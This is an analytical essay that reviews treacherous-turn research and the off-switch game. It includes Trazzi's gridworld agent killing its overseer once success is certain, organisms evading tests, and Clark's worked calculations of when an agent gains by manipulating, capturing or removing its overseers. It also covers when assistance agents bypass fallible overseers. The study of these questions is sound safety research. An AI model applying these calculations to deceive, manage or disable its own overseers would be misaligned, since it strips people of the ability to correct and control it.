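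In Armstrong's account, concealment might begin without a skilled deceiver. Suppose the overseer, S, copies the versions of the agent, L, that deliver the most crystals and shuts down any that are rude to other agents, although rudeness gets crystals faster. The versions that do best over time are rude in ways S cannot detect. L can then develop the means to hide something serious before it becomes dangerous. If it became dangerous first, S would shut it down immediately.

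*Treacherous turns in the wild* describes a similar case in a computer simulation of evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there, so they survived. They had no plan and no idea of an overseer. The case supports Armstrong's claim that selection alone can produce behaviour that appears only under test, but it is weak evidence about agents that would have to plan a takeover.

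### A gridworld where the agent turns on the shopkeeper

In *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (2018), Trazzi turned Armstrong's model into a working program. The agent, now called Link, has the bow from the start, and each episode lasts 200 steps. During the first 100 steps, a shot at the shopkeeper kills with probability 0.5. Link then receives a better bow, which kills every time.

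| What Link does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks up a heart | +1 |
| Shoots at nothing, or tries to leave the map | −1 |
| Shoots at the shopkeeper and fails to kill | −10 |
| Tries to use the heart machine while the shopkeeper is alive | −100 |
| Anything else | −0.1 |

During the first 1,000 episodes, Link learned to earn hearts with crystals and gradually discovered that it could kill the shopkeeper. After 2,000 episodes, it had learned to do both in the same episode. It delivered crystals until the better bow arrived, then killed the shopkeeper and used the machine.

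The rewards explain the timing. Let W be what Link gains from a successful kill, compared with continuing to serve. A shot succeeds with probability s and otherwise costs 10, so if we ignore the small step costs, it pays when sW > 10(1 − s), which is the same as

s > 10/(10 + W)

With the first bow, a shot is worth taking only if W is more than 10 hearts, and W was probably much smaller. The map resets whenever Link picks up a heart, and the trained Link killed the shopkeeper every time, so a kill seems to have gained him only a quicker route to the next heart. If that was worth one heart, a shot was worth taking only if its chance of success was above 10/11, or about 91%. With the second bow the chance is 100%, so a shot is worth taking for any positive W.

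A heavier penalty for missing would raise the threshold, but it could not deter a shot that never misses. The penalty of 100 for using the machine doesn't help, since it applies only while the shopkeeper is alive. The agent's behaviour changes at step 100 because the shopkeeper can no longer survive a shot, while the shopkeeper's judgement, information and attention stay the same.

### Learning by trial and error is not foresight

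Link found this out by trying it. In the comments on Trazzi's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the demonstration would be much more convincing if the agent turned on its overseer the first time. Another reader, ZachWeems, argued that a real treacherous turn requires the agent to predict the consequences of misbehaviour before acting overtly, and that Link's behaviour was closer to Goertzel's stumble. Trazzi agreed, and had already noted that Link neither modelled the shopkeeper nor concealed anything. Anyone watching the training would have seen many attacks before Link's behaviour became polished.

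An anonymous reader defended the demonstration by suggesting that the first 1,999 episodes take place in Link's mind. *AI Risk Demos*, a page on gwern.net, describes how an agent could really learn this way. It starts from an earlier toy world of Armstrong's, in which an agent gets rewards for pushing blocks into a hole and a camera ends the run after one block. A learner with no model of its world needed perhaps 100,000 trials to find the strategy that defeats the camera. A planner that can simulate the world could find such a strategy without ever acting on it, so watching its behaviour would give no warning. If the planner's model leaves out the human's ability to intervene, the planner looks safe and useful, but it may stop being so as soon as somebody improves the model.

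The page also compares killing the human with disabling the human's means of control. If the agent is sure to kill the human before they can react, it has no reason to use a move disabling the controls. If its movements are unreliable, disabling the controls becomes more attractive, but doing so still takes a move and may not be worth it. Uncertainty about success can therefore affect how the agent acts as well as whether it acts.

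Trazzi's result is also more fragile than it looks. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues retested it in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and found that the original agent had memorised a single sequence of actions and failed badly if they changed its starting position. They then randomised the positions and trained neural networks with rewards that made the turn the better choice once the agent had the stronger bow. No network learned the turn by itself. Once an agent had learned to deliver crystals, it stopped exploring and never found the more rewarding alternative.

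Ashcraft and colleagues easily trained the behaviour in by rewarding service in some runs and killing in others. When they gave these agents the stronger bow partway through an episode, the agents served first and attacked afterwards in 75 to 89% of episodes, depending on the training method. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US programme that funded the work, also reports no natural treacherous turn in the environments its evaluation team tried.

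In the "absent supervisor" gridworld, the networks did learn to take the forbidden short cut only when the supervisor was away. Ashcraft and colleagues class this as trained-in behaviour too, because the supervisor was present in half of the episodes. But that is how the environment normally works, so it seems fairer to say that the networks learned from ordinary rewards to exploit an absence they had encountered many times. They failed to learn the rarer and longer sequence of serving, waiting and killing. These experiments suggest that trial and error is a poor way to discover a treacherous turn, but they provide much less evidence about an agent that can plan one.

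### Pricing the alternatives to killing

Link could only serve or shoot, but a more capable agent could also manage its overseers. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark divides the power to veto into *capacity*, meaning that the switch exists and people can use it, and *propensity*, meaning how likely they are to use it. Removing the overseers destroys capacity, whereas managing them lowers propensity and leaves the switch in place.

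Clark considers four responses to oversight. The agent can comply, make itself indispensable, influence people's reasons for intervening, or remove them. The second and third are both forms of managing. Complying counts as zero, and the net gain from any other response is

(chance of success × loss avoided) − cost of trying − (chance of provoking an intervention × extra loss if it happens)

Successful removal avoids the whole loss from oversight, but the agent also gives up whatever people supply, such as electricity, hardware and maintenance.

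Suppose a goal is worth 100 to the agent if nobody intervenes. Overseers intervene one time in eight and reduce that value by 80 when they do, so the agent loses 10 on average. An influence campaign uses up 0.5, has an even chance of halving that average loss, and has a 1% chance of provoking an intervention that takes away 80. Its net gain is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 − 0.01 × (80 − 10) = 1.3. Trying to remove the overseers uses up nothing, but people notice every failed attempt and respond by taking away the full 100.

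| The agent's position | Gain from managing | Gain from removal |
|---|---|---|
| People supply 30 of the 100; removal succeeds 90% of the time | 1.3 | −27 |
| People supply 2; removal succeeds 90% of the time | 1.3 | −1.8 |
| People supply 2; removal succeeds 95% of the time | 1.3 | 3.1 |

An agent's power favours managing people over killing them only up to a point. An agent that depends on people for 30 units of value would lose by removing them even if success were certain, because it would give up 30 to avoid a loss of 10. An agent that depends on them for only 2 still does better by managing them if removal fails one time in ten, but removal becomes the better choice if it fails one time in twenty.

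Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion about humanity as a whole. If an AI does not care about people, they can stay as well off as they were before AI only while they have enough leverage over it. Their leverage is the sum of what the AI would lose without their help and what it would lose in a conflict with them, both measured as shares of what the AI can produce. This sum must exceed the share of resources that people need. If people need 20%, and the AI would lose 15% without their help and 10% in a conflict, their leverage can be enough. If the AI's output then grows tenfold while the loss from conflict stays the same in absolute terms, the 10% shrinks to 1%. With the other share still at 15%, the total of 16% is too small.

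Mohseni assumes without proof that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable, but new tasks for people could keep the AI dependent on them. Mohseni also accepts the objection that an AI that needs nothing from people might leave them alone, provided it does not want the land, energy and materials they use.

Humanity's usefulness to an agent does little to protect the particular people who can switch it off. As Clark points out, an agent that locks out a few operators still has everyone else to supply its electricity. The lower rows of the table may therefore apply to an individual overseer even when the agent depends heavily on people in general. The overseer is protected by the likelihood that an attempt to remove them will fail or that others will notice and respond. As with Link's penalties, a severe response deters an agent only if the agent thinks its attempt might fail.

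An overseer who almost never intervenes is hardly worth managing either, because the possible gain from a campaign shrinks as overseers intervene less, while the effort it takes stays the same. In the example, influence stops being worthwhile once overseers step in less than one time in sixteen, which brings the average loss from oversight below 5. Clark concedes that the comparison covers only a single decision, so it leaves out an agent that first manages its overseers and then removes them once they have become less watchful.

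Clark checks the reasoning against employees and companies, which face similar choices about the people they answer to. Employees and companies almost never remove those people, but they often lobby them, withhold information from them or become too useful to replace. The comparison seems right that managing an overseer is more common than removing it when removal is likely to fail and would draw a severe response. It is less reassuring about an agent that is unlikely to fail and wouldn't face a severe response.

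### Earning trust and managing consent

An agent can also make a veto less likely by doing good work. Clark calls this trust if the overseers keep both their full ability to intervene and an accurate view of what the agent does. Clark calls it capture if the agent instead lowers the chance of a veto by degrading the overseers' information, options or ability to coordinate. Guaranteeing the overseers an accurate view of the agent would distinguish the two, because only an agent that relied on capture would lose its advantage.

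This distinction depends on the overseers' competence. If they can no longer evaluate the agent's actions, an accurate report does not help them, and they cannot give informed consent to leaving it alone. By Clark's definition, any fall in their readiness to intervene then counts as capture, even if the agent has deceived nobody. A fixed-goal agent may have less reason to remove overseers who have poor judgement and lack information, but it also has no way to earn their trust.

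### A goal that includes human welfare

An agent with a good enough goal could still have reason to do these things, because even a goal that requires people to exist and flourish does not require them to stay in charge. As Clark argues, a goal of human welfare does rule out killing off humanity, though the wording matters, because an empty world would satisfy a goal such as "minimise human suffering".

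Oversight could still set back such an agent's goal. Overseers may stop a project because of legal liability, competition or political pressure, and some of those stops will reduce welfare. Managing the overseers would avoid that loss, and it needn't hurt anyone in a way that matters under the agent's goal.

Perhaps the goal does count it, because manipulation harms the people manipulated. Clark's main result concerns the size of that harm. Let h be the overseers' share of the population whose welfare the goal adds up, and let k be the fraction of an overseer's own welfare that manipulation destroys, which is at most 1. Manipulating all of them costs the goal kh of its total. If N is the agent's net gain from managing, as a fraction of the goal's full value, the goal itself deters managing only when

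N ≤ kh

Since k cannot exceed 1, deterrence requires h to be at least N. Clark estimates that roughly 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people hold a veto over frontier AI, counting laboratory staff and regulators, which makes h about 2.5 in a million. To deter a campaign that gains a thousandth of the goal's value, about 8 million people would have to share the veto. Clark does not estimate N, and if managing the overseer loses the agent more than it gains, no deterrent is needed.

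Killing all 20,000 overseers would reduce the goal's total by the same 2.5 millionths, so a welfare goal protects humanity but gives the agent's overseers almost no protection. Their safety still depends on the chance that an attempt fails and on the response that would follow. The value of h depends heavily on how many people the goal counts and whether the overseers are among them. In a town of 10,000 people with 200 of its own residents as overseers, h is 2%. If an agent counts only its users' welfare and none of its overseers are users, h is zero.

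### Where the result fails

Clark acknowledges that the result depends heavily on three conditions. One is that the goal adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight. If the goal instead gave priority to the worst-off, harm to a single overseer could count very heavily. If it treated people's autonomy as a constraint that no other gain could outweigh, it would forbid manipulating even one person.

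Another condition is that only the manipulated overseers are worse off. On some theories of welfare, everyone who lives under a power they can't hold to account is worse off, even if it treats them well. The harm then grows with the whole population, so it is no longer negligible just because there are few overseers. Nor is it negligible if the agent works through public opinion, because it then has to manipulate far more people. Clark accepts that few developed theories of welfare meet the first two conditions, but defends them by arguing that developers tend to define welfare in terms they can measure, which may leave out autonomy.

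The formula also assumes that the goal's full value equals the population's entire welfare. Most systems add only a little to that total, and an agent cannot gain more by avoiding vetoes than its own work contributes. If a system contributes one millionth of human welfare, killing overseers who make up 2.5 millionths of the population would lose more of the goal's value than avoiding their vetoes could add. The result therefore applies mainly to systems that would transform the world.

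The remaining condition is that the agent sees no value in being corrected. Clark regards this as the sharpest limit on the result. If the agent expects its overseers to catch some of its mistakes, managing the overseers means losing those corrections. Let F be the value of the lost corrections as a fraction of the goal's value. The goal then deters managing when N ≤ kh + F, and F does not shrink as the population grows. F can be large enough to protect 20,000 overseers, or even one.

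The agent's calculation also depends, through F, on the overseer's judgement and information. F is large when the overseer usually objects for good reasons. It is small when the objections are mostly mistaken or the overseer can't see what the agent is doing, and it falls further as the agent makes fewer mistakes.

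## An agent that serves the overseer: how many wrong vetoes it will accept

An agent that benefits from its overseer's corrections loses that benefit if it escapes them. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built partly on ideas from *Corrigibility*, provides a way to calculate the loss. The game's agent is an assistance agent, so it wants whatever its overseer wants but is unsure what that is. It will accept some wrong vetoes from a fallible overseer who also stops enough bad actions. The number depends on how good the overseer's judgement is and how confident the agent is in its own.

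### The off-switch game

The agent is considering a single action that is worth U to the overseer, where U can be positive or negative. The overseer knows U, but the agent knows only how likely each possible value is. The agent moves first and has three options:

1. It can bypass the overseer and take the action, for a payoff of U.
2. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
3. It can defer by proposing the action and waiting. The payoff is U if the overseer allows the action and 0 if the overseer switches the agent off.

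The agent decides whether the overseer gets a say because the model was meant to show when an agent has an incentive to bypass oversight, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). The game has no separate move for killing the overseer, but a plan that involved killing them would have a very low U, because U measures what the overseer wants. The agent could also avoid a veto in gentler ways.

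Let π(U) be the probability that the overseer allows an action worth U, and let E[ ] stand for an average over the agent's beliefs about U. Deferring is then worth E[π(U)U]. An agent that decides alone acts if E[U] is positive and switches itself off if E[U] is negative, which gives it max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The agent gains by deferring when Δ is above zero. In the drone example, the ideal operator raised the assistance agent's expected payoff from 1 to 7, so Δ was 6.

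### Perfect judges and random vetoes

A perfect judge allows every action with a positive U and vetoes every action with a negative one. An agent that defers to such a judge keeps all the benefits it would get by acting alone and avoids all the harm. It also does better than an agent that switches itself off, which avoids the harm but gets none of the benefits. Δ is the smaller of these two advantages:

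Δ = min(P(U < 0) × average harm, P(U > 0) × average benefit)

Neither quantity can be negative, so the agent never loses by deferring to a perfect judge. It strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as their first theorem.

The gain is smaller when the agent is more confident. Suppose the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10. A perfect judge adds about 4 to the expected payoff if the standard deviation is 20, but only about 0.8 if it is 10, because the agent then thinks the action is much less likely to be harmful.

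The off switch is valuable to the agent only because the overseer's vetoes depend on U. Suppose a random fault stops the agent with the same probability whatever the action is worth. Risking the fault can't be better for the agent than the better of acting directly and switching itself off. If the fault blocked three drone strikes in ten, the assistance agent would expect 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 by risking it, instead of the 1 it gets by acting directly. A fixed-goal agent treats every veto like a random fault, because it learns nothing from a veto about what it should do.

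On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that two conditions together give an agent an incentive to defer. The agent must be uncertain how good its action is, and a veto must be more likely when the action is bad. An agent that is certain of U doesn't meet the first condition, and a shutdown caused by lightning doesn't meet the second.

### An agent with no doubts

If the agent is certain that U is 10, the overseer can't tell it anything new and might wrongly veto the action. If the agent is certain that U is −10, it would switch itself off, and deferring only risks the overseer letting the action through. In both cases Δ is at most zero. It equals zero only if the overseer is sure to judge the action correctly, and then the agent is indifferent between deferring and deciding alone.

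An assistance agent that becomes certain therefore has much the same reason to avoid a fallible overseer as a fixed-goal agent does. Clark accepts that oversight stops being a loss for an agent that is uncertain of its objective. This holds only if the overseer is rational enough and the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a version in which the overseer first tells the agent about their preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The agent uses these comparisons to estimate what the overseer wants, then chooses whether to defer. If communicating reduces the agent's utility even slightly, this breaks the tie, and an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational overseer. Benavoli and colleagues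 conclude that people who want to keep an off switch should not penalise the agent for asking.

Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that nobody would need an off switch if designers had set up the agent's learning correctly and it had truly removed the uncertainty. An agent that is certain but wrong is dangerous because it has the same incentive to bypass its overseer as one that is certain and right, and it can't detect the mistake from its own calculations.

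### A toddler in a self-driving car

An agent with some doubt may still have reason not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school. Something might be wrong with its driving, but a toddler could hardly work out what, or respond sensibly.

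The toddler's poor judgement is the only one of its many weaknesses that matters to the argument. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. How easily an assistance agent could overpower its overseer affects its behaviour only if it already has a reason to avoid the veto.

An overseer's judgement also varies with the situation. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a distracted adult in a self-driving car. By the time they have turned their attention back to the road and worked out how to drive, their decision may be worse than the car's best guess. The car shouldn't wait for them, even if they are a good driver.

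To study overseers between the perfect judge and the toddler, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of noisy judgement:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how noisy the overseer's judgement is. At β = 0 the overseer is perfect, and as β grows their decision approaches a coin toss. For any β in between, mistakes become less likely as the stakes rise. With β = 10, the overseer wrongly allows an action worth −1 about 48% of the time, but an action worth −40 less than 2% of the time.

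### The second theorem

The second theorem gives the incentive to defer for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The variance σ² measures the agent's uncertainty, and |μ| is the absolute value of μ. The slope π′ is the rate at which the overseer becomes more likely to allow an action as the action gets better, and E[π′] is its average over the agent's beliefs. C stands for a correction, in which the overseer overrides what the agent would have done alone. A correction is a veto if μ is positive and permission to go ahead if μ is negative, since the agent would then have switched itself off.

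The formula follows from a standard fact about normal distributions, that E[π(U)U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. When μ is positive, the agent would get μ by acting alone. Subtracting μ from E[π(U)U] leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability of a veto.

The second term, |μ|Pr(C), is the utility the agent would expect to lose from corrections if they were independent of U. The first term is what the agent gains because the overseer's decisions depend on U. If E[π′] is negative, the overseer tends to veto better actions more often than worse ones, and the agent should never defer. An overseer who almost always gives the same answer also adds little, because that answer carries little information about the action.

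For an agent with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, the formula gives these results:

| Noise β | Chance of a veto | Gain because vetoes depend on U | Cost if vetoes were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 7.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 35% | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 40% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 40 | 44% | 2.3 | 4.4 | −2.1 |

The overseer vetoes only a little more often as β rises, but the vetoes become much less informative. At β = 20, the actions that the overseer vetoes are worth exactly zero on average, so the agent is indifferent between deferring and acting. For normal beliefs and this kind of noise, the general condition for deferring is

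β < σ² / (2|μ|)

Halving the standard deviation σ to 10 cuts the limit on β from 20 to 5. The toddler's car has a small σ, a large μ and a passenger with a large β, all of which favour a bypass. If μ is zero, the agent has no preference between acting and not acting, so it loses nothing by deferring to any overseer in the model.

Under the noise model, the agent tolerates a noisier overseer when the stakes are higher. If every possible value of U becomes ten times as large, σ² grows a hundredfold and μ tenfold, so the agent will accept an overseer with ten times as much noise. This is reasonable for people who take more care when more is at stake, but it poorly describes a toddler who presses buttons regardless of the stakes, or an operator who makes mistakes because the stakes are high and time is short.

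### Counting wrong vetoes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about normal beliefs and a particular kind of noise. They showed that five numbers are enough to decide whether the agent should defer:

- p, the probability that the action is good;
- G, the average benefit of the action if it is good;
- L, the average harm if it is bad;
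- w, the probability that the overseer vetoes a good action;
- r, the probability that the overseer vetoes a bad one.

The signs and subscripts printed in their paper are inconsistent, but the result takes only a few lines to derive. Bypassing the overseer gives an expected payoff of

pG − (1 − p)L

If the agent defers, it gets the benefit only when the overseer allows a good action and causes the harm only when the overseer allows a bad one:

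p(1 − w)G − (1 − p)(1 − r)L

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that bypassing is better when

pwG > (1 − p)rL

An agent that expects its action to be good overall bypasses the overseer when the expected value lost to wrong vetoes is larger than the expected harm that correct vetoes avert. If it expects the action to be bad overall, its alternative to deferring is to switch itself off.

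For the assistance agent in the drone example, p = 0.7, G = 10 and L = 20, so it bypasses the operator when 7w > 6r. It expects 1 point from a bypass.

| Operator | Good strikes vetoed | Bad strikes vetoed | Expected payoff from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0% | 100% | 7 |
| Overcautious | 60% | 100% | 2.8 |
| Ideal when awake, but asleep nine times in ten | 0% | 10% | 1.6 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
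| Vetoes everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The overcautious operator stops more than half of the good strikes, and the agent still does better by deferring. Deferring would remain the better choice until the operator vetoed about 86% of good strikes. A fixed-goal drone would have a strong motive to attack this operator, who stops 72% of all its strikes.

Suppose the overseer is a sleepy operator, who is awake only part of the time but judges equally well whenever they are awake. Wrong and right vetoes become rarer in the same proportion, so whichever of pwG and (1 − p)rL was larger remains larger. The agent therefore gains or loses less by deferring, but the better option stays the same. For a fixed-goal agent, in contrast, the chance of intervention largely determines the motive for removing the overseer.

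This holds only if the strike goes ahead when the operator doesn't answer. If silence counts as a refusal, a sleeping operator blocks good and bad strikes alike, and the agent has much more reason to bypass the operator. It also assumes that asking doesn't lower the payoff. The sleepy operator adds only 0.6 points to the expected payoff, so the agent wouldn't ask if waiting for an answer lowered the payoff by 1 point. An agent that expects its action to do harm should switch itself off, which is safer than proposing the action to a sleeping operator.

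Wängberg and colleagues describe a fallible person as someone who sometimes tries to get the worst outcome. Benavoli and colleagues object that this is counterintuitive, and it is certainly a poor description of how people make mistakes. But when the overseer has only two choices, the wrong one is always the worst one, so the description doesn't affect the calculation. It would matter if the overseer could choose between several corrections, some better than others.

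In the off-switch game with one agent, replacing an overseer with a worse judge always makes deferring less attractive. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) describes an exception with two agents. Each agent can choose one of two actions or let a human choose for it, and the human chooses rationally with a known probability. In one example, the agents are unsure whether they are in a game where each has a single best action or one like rock-paper-scissors, where each agent's best action depends on what the other does. For some beliefs about which game it is in, an agent becomes more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational. This result, which Dable-Heath and colleagues call counterintuitive, suggests that conclusions from the one-agent game may not hold for groups of agents with conflicting interests.

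### Booking a hotel

The same condition can lead an agent to accept very different numbers of mistakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so the expected value of booking without asking is 10.

There is a 60% chance that Alice would like the hotel, and its average value to her would then be 30. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Her wrong vetoes lose part of the 18, and her wrong approvals lead to bookings worth −20 on average. Asking is worth

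0.6 × (1 − ε) × 30 − 0.4 × ε × 20 = 18 − 26ε

This is more than 10 when ε is below 8/26, so Rob will defer to Alice if she gets less than about 31% of her answers wrong.

In Neth's second case, Rob is more optimistic and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is now worth 40. There is a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel, with an average value of 45, and if she would not like it, its average value is −5. Asking is worth

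0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Even a perfect Alice adds only 0.5 to what Rob expects. Rob defers only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

Suppose Alice is wrong 2% of the time and says no. Rob initially thought there was a 10% chance she would dislike the hotel, and her answer raises this to about 84%. But Rob still expects to do better by booking, because obeying a mistaken veto loses a hotel worth 45 on average, while ignoring a correct one loses only 5. The average value of booking after Alice says no is about 2.8.

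Rob's estimate of ε reflects both Alice's judgement and anything else that could distort her answer. Neth mentions a poor audio connection that turns "yes" into "no", and people who deceive others or themselves about what they want. A better microphone could therefore make Rob more willing to defer even if Alice's judgement stayed the same. Benavoli and colleagues show that an overseer whose only weakness is failing to tell similar options apart has no incentive to lie to an agent that serves them. If the overseer also makes random errors, a misleading message can sometimes serve them better than an honest one in a single game. An overseer with no reason to lie might still not believe that the agent serves them, or might deceive themselves.

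Neth objects to the obvious remedy of building Rob to assume that Alice's answers are always right, because an agent also needs an accurate picture of human psychology for other work. An agent that couldn't imagine a misleading statement would do badly at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and people would be unlikely to use it for important tasks.

### Confidence and catastrophe

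The 1.2% limit is low, but Rob gives up at most 0.5 of an expected 40.5 by booking without asking. Suppose an agent is instead considering a plan with a 99% chance of being worth 40 and a 1% chance of being worth −2,000. It is even more confident than Rob that the plan is good, and it expects 19.6 from going ahead. If the overseer's error rate is ε, wrong vetoes lose 39.6ε and right vetoes avert a loss of 20(1 − ε), so the agent defers as long as ε is below about 34%.

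An agent can therefore be very confident and still accept many wrong vetoes, provided it takes the possibility of a disaster seriously. But this depends on the agent's own beliefs. If it gave the disaster no chance, it would bypass any overseer who might make a mistake.

Neth illustrates this with Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An agent may go ahead without asking if it is confident people would accept the plan and thinks they might send a misleading signal. This reasoning looks acceptable if the agent's prior (its beliefs before anyone answers) is sensible, but it can lead to something terrible if the prior is strange. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, but Neth argues that specifying the right prior over what people want is presumably just as hard.

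For any error rate above zero, a confident enough prior would make the agent bypass its overseer. This rules out a guarantee that assistance agents will always defer, but it doesn't establish how often they would fail to. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals about preferences seem too common to assume failures will be rare. The second reply is weaker, because the effect of common mistakes depends on how much harm the agent thinks a veto could prevent. In the first hotel example, the agent would still have deferred to an overseer who got 30% of answers wrong.

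### Hearing an overseer without obeying them

Rob might ignore Alice's veto and still want to know what she thinks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their first theorem to a result from decision theory about the value of information. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. The agent can always ignore what it learns and choose as it would have anyway. (Neth also argues that some agents would have reason to refuse free information, which a later section discusses.)

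Neth points out that deferring differs from learning, because an agent that defers gives up its choice. If Alice says no, Rob can't book the hotel if it has deferred to her, but can still book it if it was only listening. If Alice is a perfect judge, the difference doesn't matter, because Rob would always want to follow her answer. When she is wrong 2% of the time in the second hotel example, deferring is worth 40.5 − 0.82 = 39.68, but listening is worth 40, the same as booking without asking.

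In this case Rob books regardless of what Alice says, so listening to her makes no difference. It becomes useful if she can say more than yes or no. Suppose half of her correct vetoes come with a reason Rob can check, such as building work next door, and her mistaken vetoes never do. Rob can then cancel when a veto comes with such a reason and book otherwise. This raises the expected payoff to about 40.2, which is more than he would get by obeying Alice or by not asking her.

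Listening to an overseer can be useful even when she is usually wrong. In the first hotel example, if Alice gave the wrong answer more than about 69% of the time, Rob would do best to ask her and then do the opposite.

More generally, according to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment (2025)*, under standard conditions an agent willingly lets an expert decide if and only if it would adopt the expert's probabilities as its own on learning them. Alice's veto raises Rob's estimate of the chance that she would dislike the hotel from 10% to 84%. But Rob doesn't fully adopt her view, and its remaining doubt is enough to make it book the hotel.

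An assistance agent with a fallible overseer may therefore have a reason to disable the off switch, but by the same calculation it has no reason to silence the overseer. What the overseer says can help it choose, and it can ignore anything unhelpful. Killing the overseer would destroy this source of information and most of what the agent is trying to achieve. Bypassing the overseer on one decision is also usually better than permanently disabling the switch, because the agent may want to defer to them on another.

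This protects the overseer much better than it protects their authority. Such an agent would still listen to the overseer, but Neth calls this "cold comfort", since the agent might then ignore what it heard. Neth also raises the worry that Rob could have an incentive to change Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. An agent could do this while still deferring to its overseer every time.

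The protection depends on the agent serving the overseer. If a company employs someone to supervise an agent that serves its customers, the agent will value the supervisor's vetoes only as far as they reflect what the customers want.

The agent may also have sources of information other than the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might disable the switch, find out what it wanted to know, and then decide for itself. Their game also assumes that the overseer knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds new incentives to disable the switch when the agent and the overseer each see only part of the situation.

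### Uncertainty and usefulness

Uncertainty can make an agent defer only if the agent represents it. Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with randomly generated preferences and 30 noisy comparisons for the agent to learn from. The agent never deferred when it kept only its best estimate of the preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, but it sometimes did when it kept a range of possible preferences. An approximate range led to much the same decisions as a more exact one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* proves that an agent with a fallible overseer stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the overseer wants.

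The simulation tells us more about the model than about real systems, since an agent designed to be certain has no reason to ask. Still, it shows that a fairly rough estimate of uncertainty may be good enough. Hadfield-Menell was less optimistic about advanced systems, and said on AXRP in 2021 that the methods then available could not track the kinds of uncertainty those systems would need.

Designers could try to solve the problem by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who builds an agent for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research what customers tend to want, and the agent gets a noisy indication of what this customer wants. To keep the agent uncertain, the designer can tell it that the indication is less reliable than it is.

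This strengthened the agent's incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point it made the agent less useful. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. An agent that disregards good evidence about its customer will propose worse actions. The customer can veto a bad proposal, but in this game a veto doesn't produce a better one.

The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. An agent with only one possible action just has to decide whether to propose it, but an agent with many must first find a good one, which requires the evidence it has been told to distrust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an AI's incentive to accept oversight is likely to become harder to maintain as its decisions become more complex.

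Designers could instead make the agent overestimate its overseer's competence. The agent defers when β < σ²/(2|μ|), so halving its estimate of β has the same effect on that decision as doubling its variance σ². The agent could still use all its evidence to choose a proposal. But it would also accept vetoes that do more harm than good, and if it overrated its overseer enough, it would defer even to a toddler.

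## What the overseer knows: deferring under unequal information

The overseer in the off-switch game knows exactly what the agent's action is worth. Real overseers often don't, because the agent may have read code or checked sensors that they haven't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Andrew Garber and colleagues study an overseer and an agent who both reason perfectly but each see only part of the situation. The paper shows that missing information alone can make an assistance agent bypass its overseer.

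### Two partial views

The game begins with a hidden state, which includes everything that affects the value of the agent's action, such as what the overseer wants. The overseer and the agent each make a separate observation that may reveal something about the state. The agent then acts, switches itself off or defers to the overseer, as in the original game. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action happened.

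A policy is a rule for what a player does after each possible observation. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for the agent and one for the overseer, with the highest average payoff. In such a pair, the overseer takes account of when the agent asks. If the agent asks only when it has seen something worrying, the overseer can treat any request as a warning.

### The file-deletion game

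In the paper's main example, an overseer wants an agent to delete some files. The overseer's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the overseer knows which. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. Legacy code works on 1.0 and modern code works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoff is 0 if the code doesn't run. If it does run, the payoffs are:

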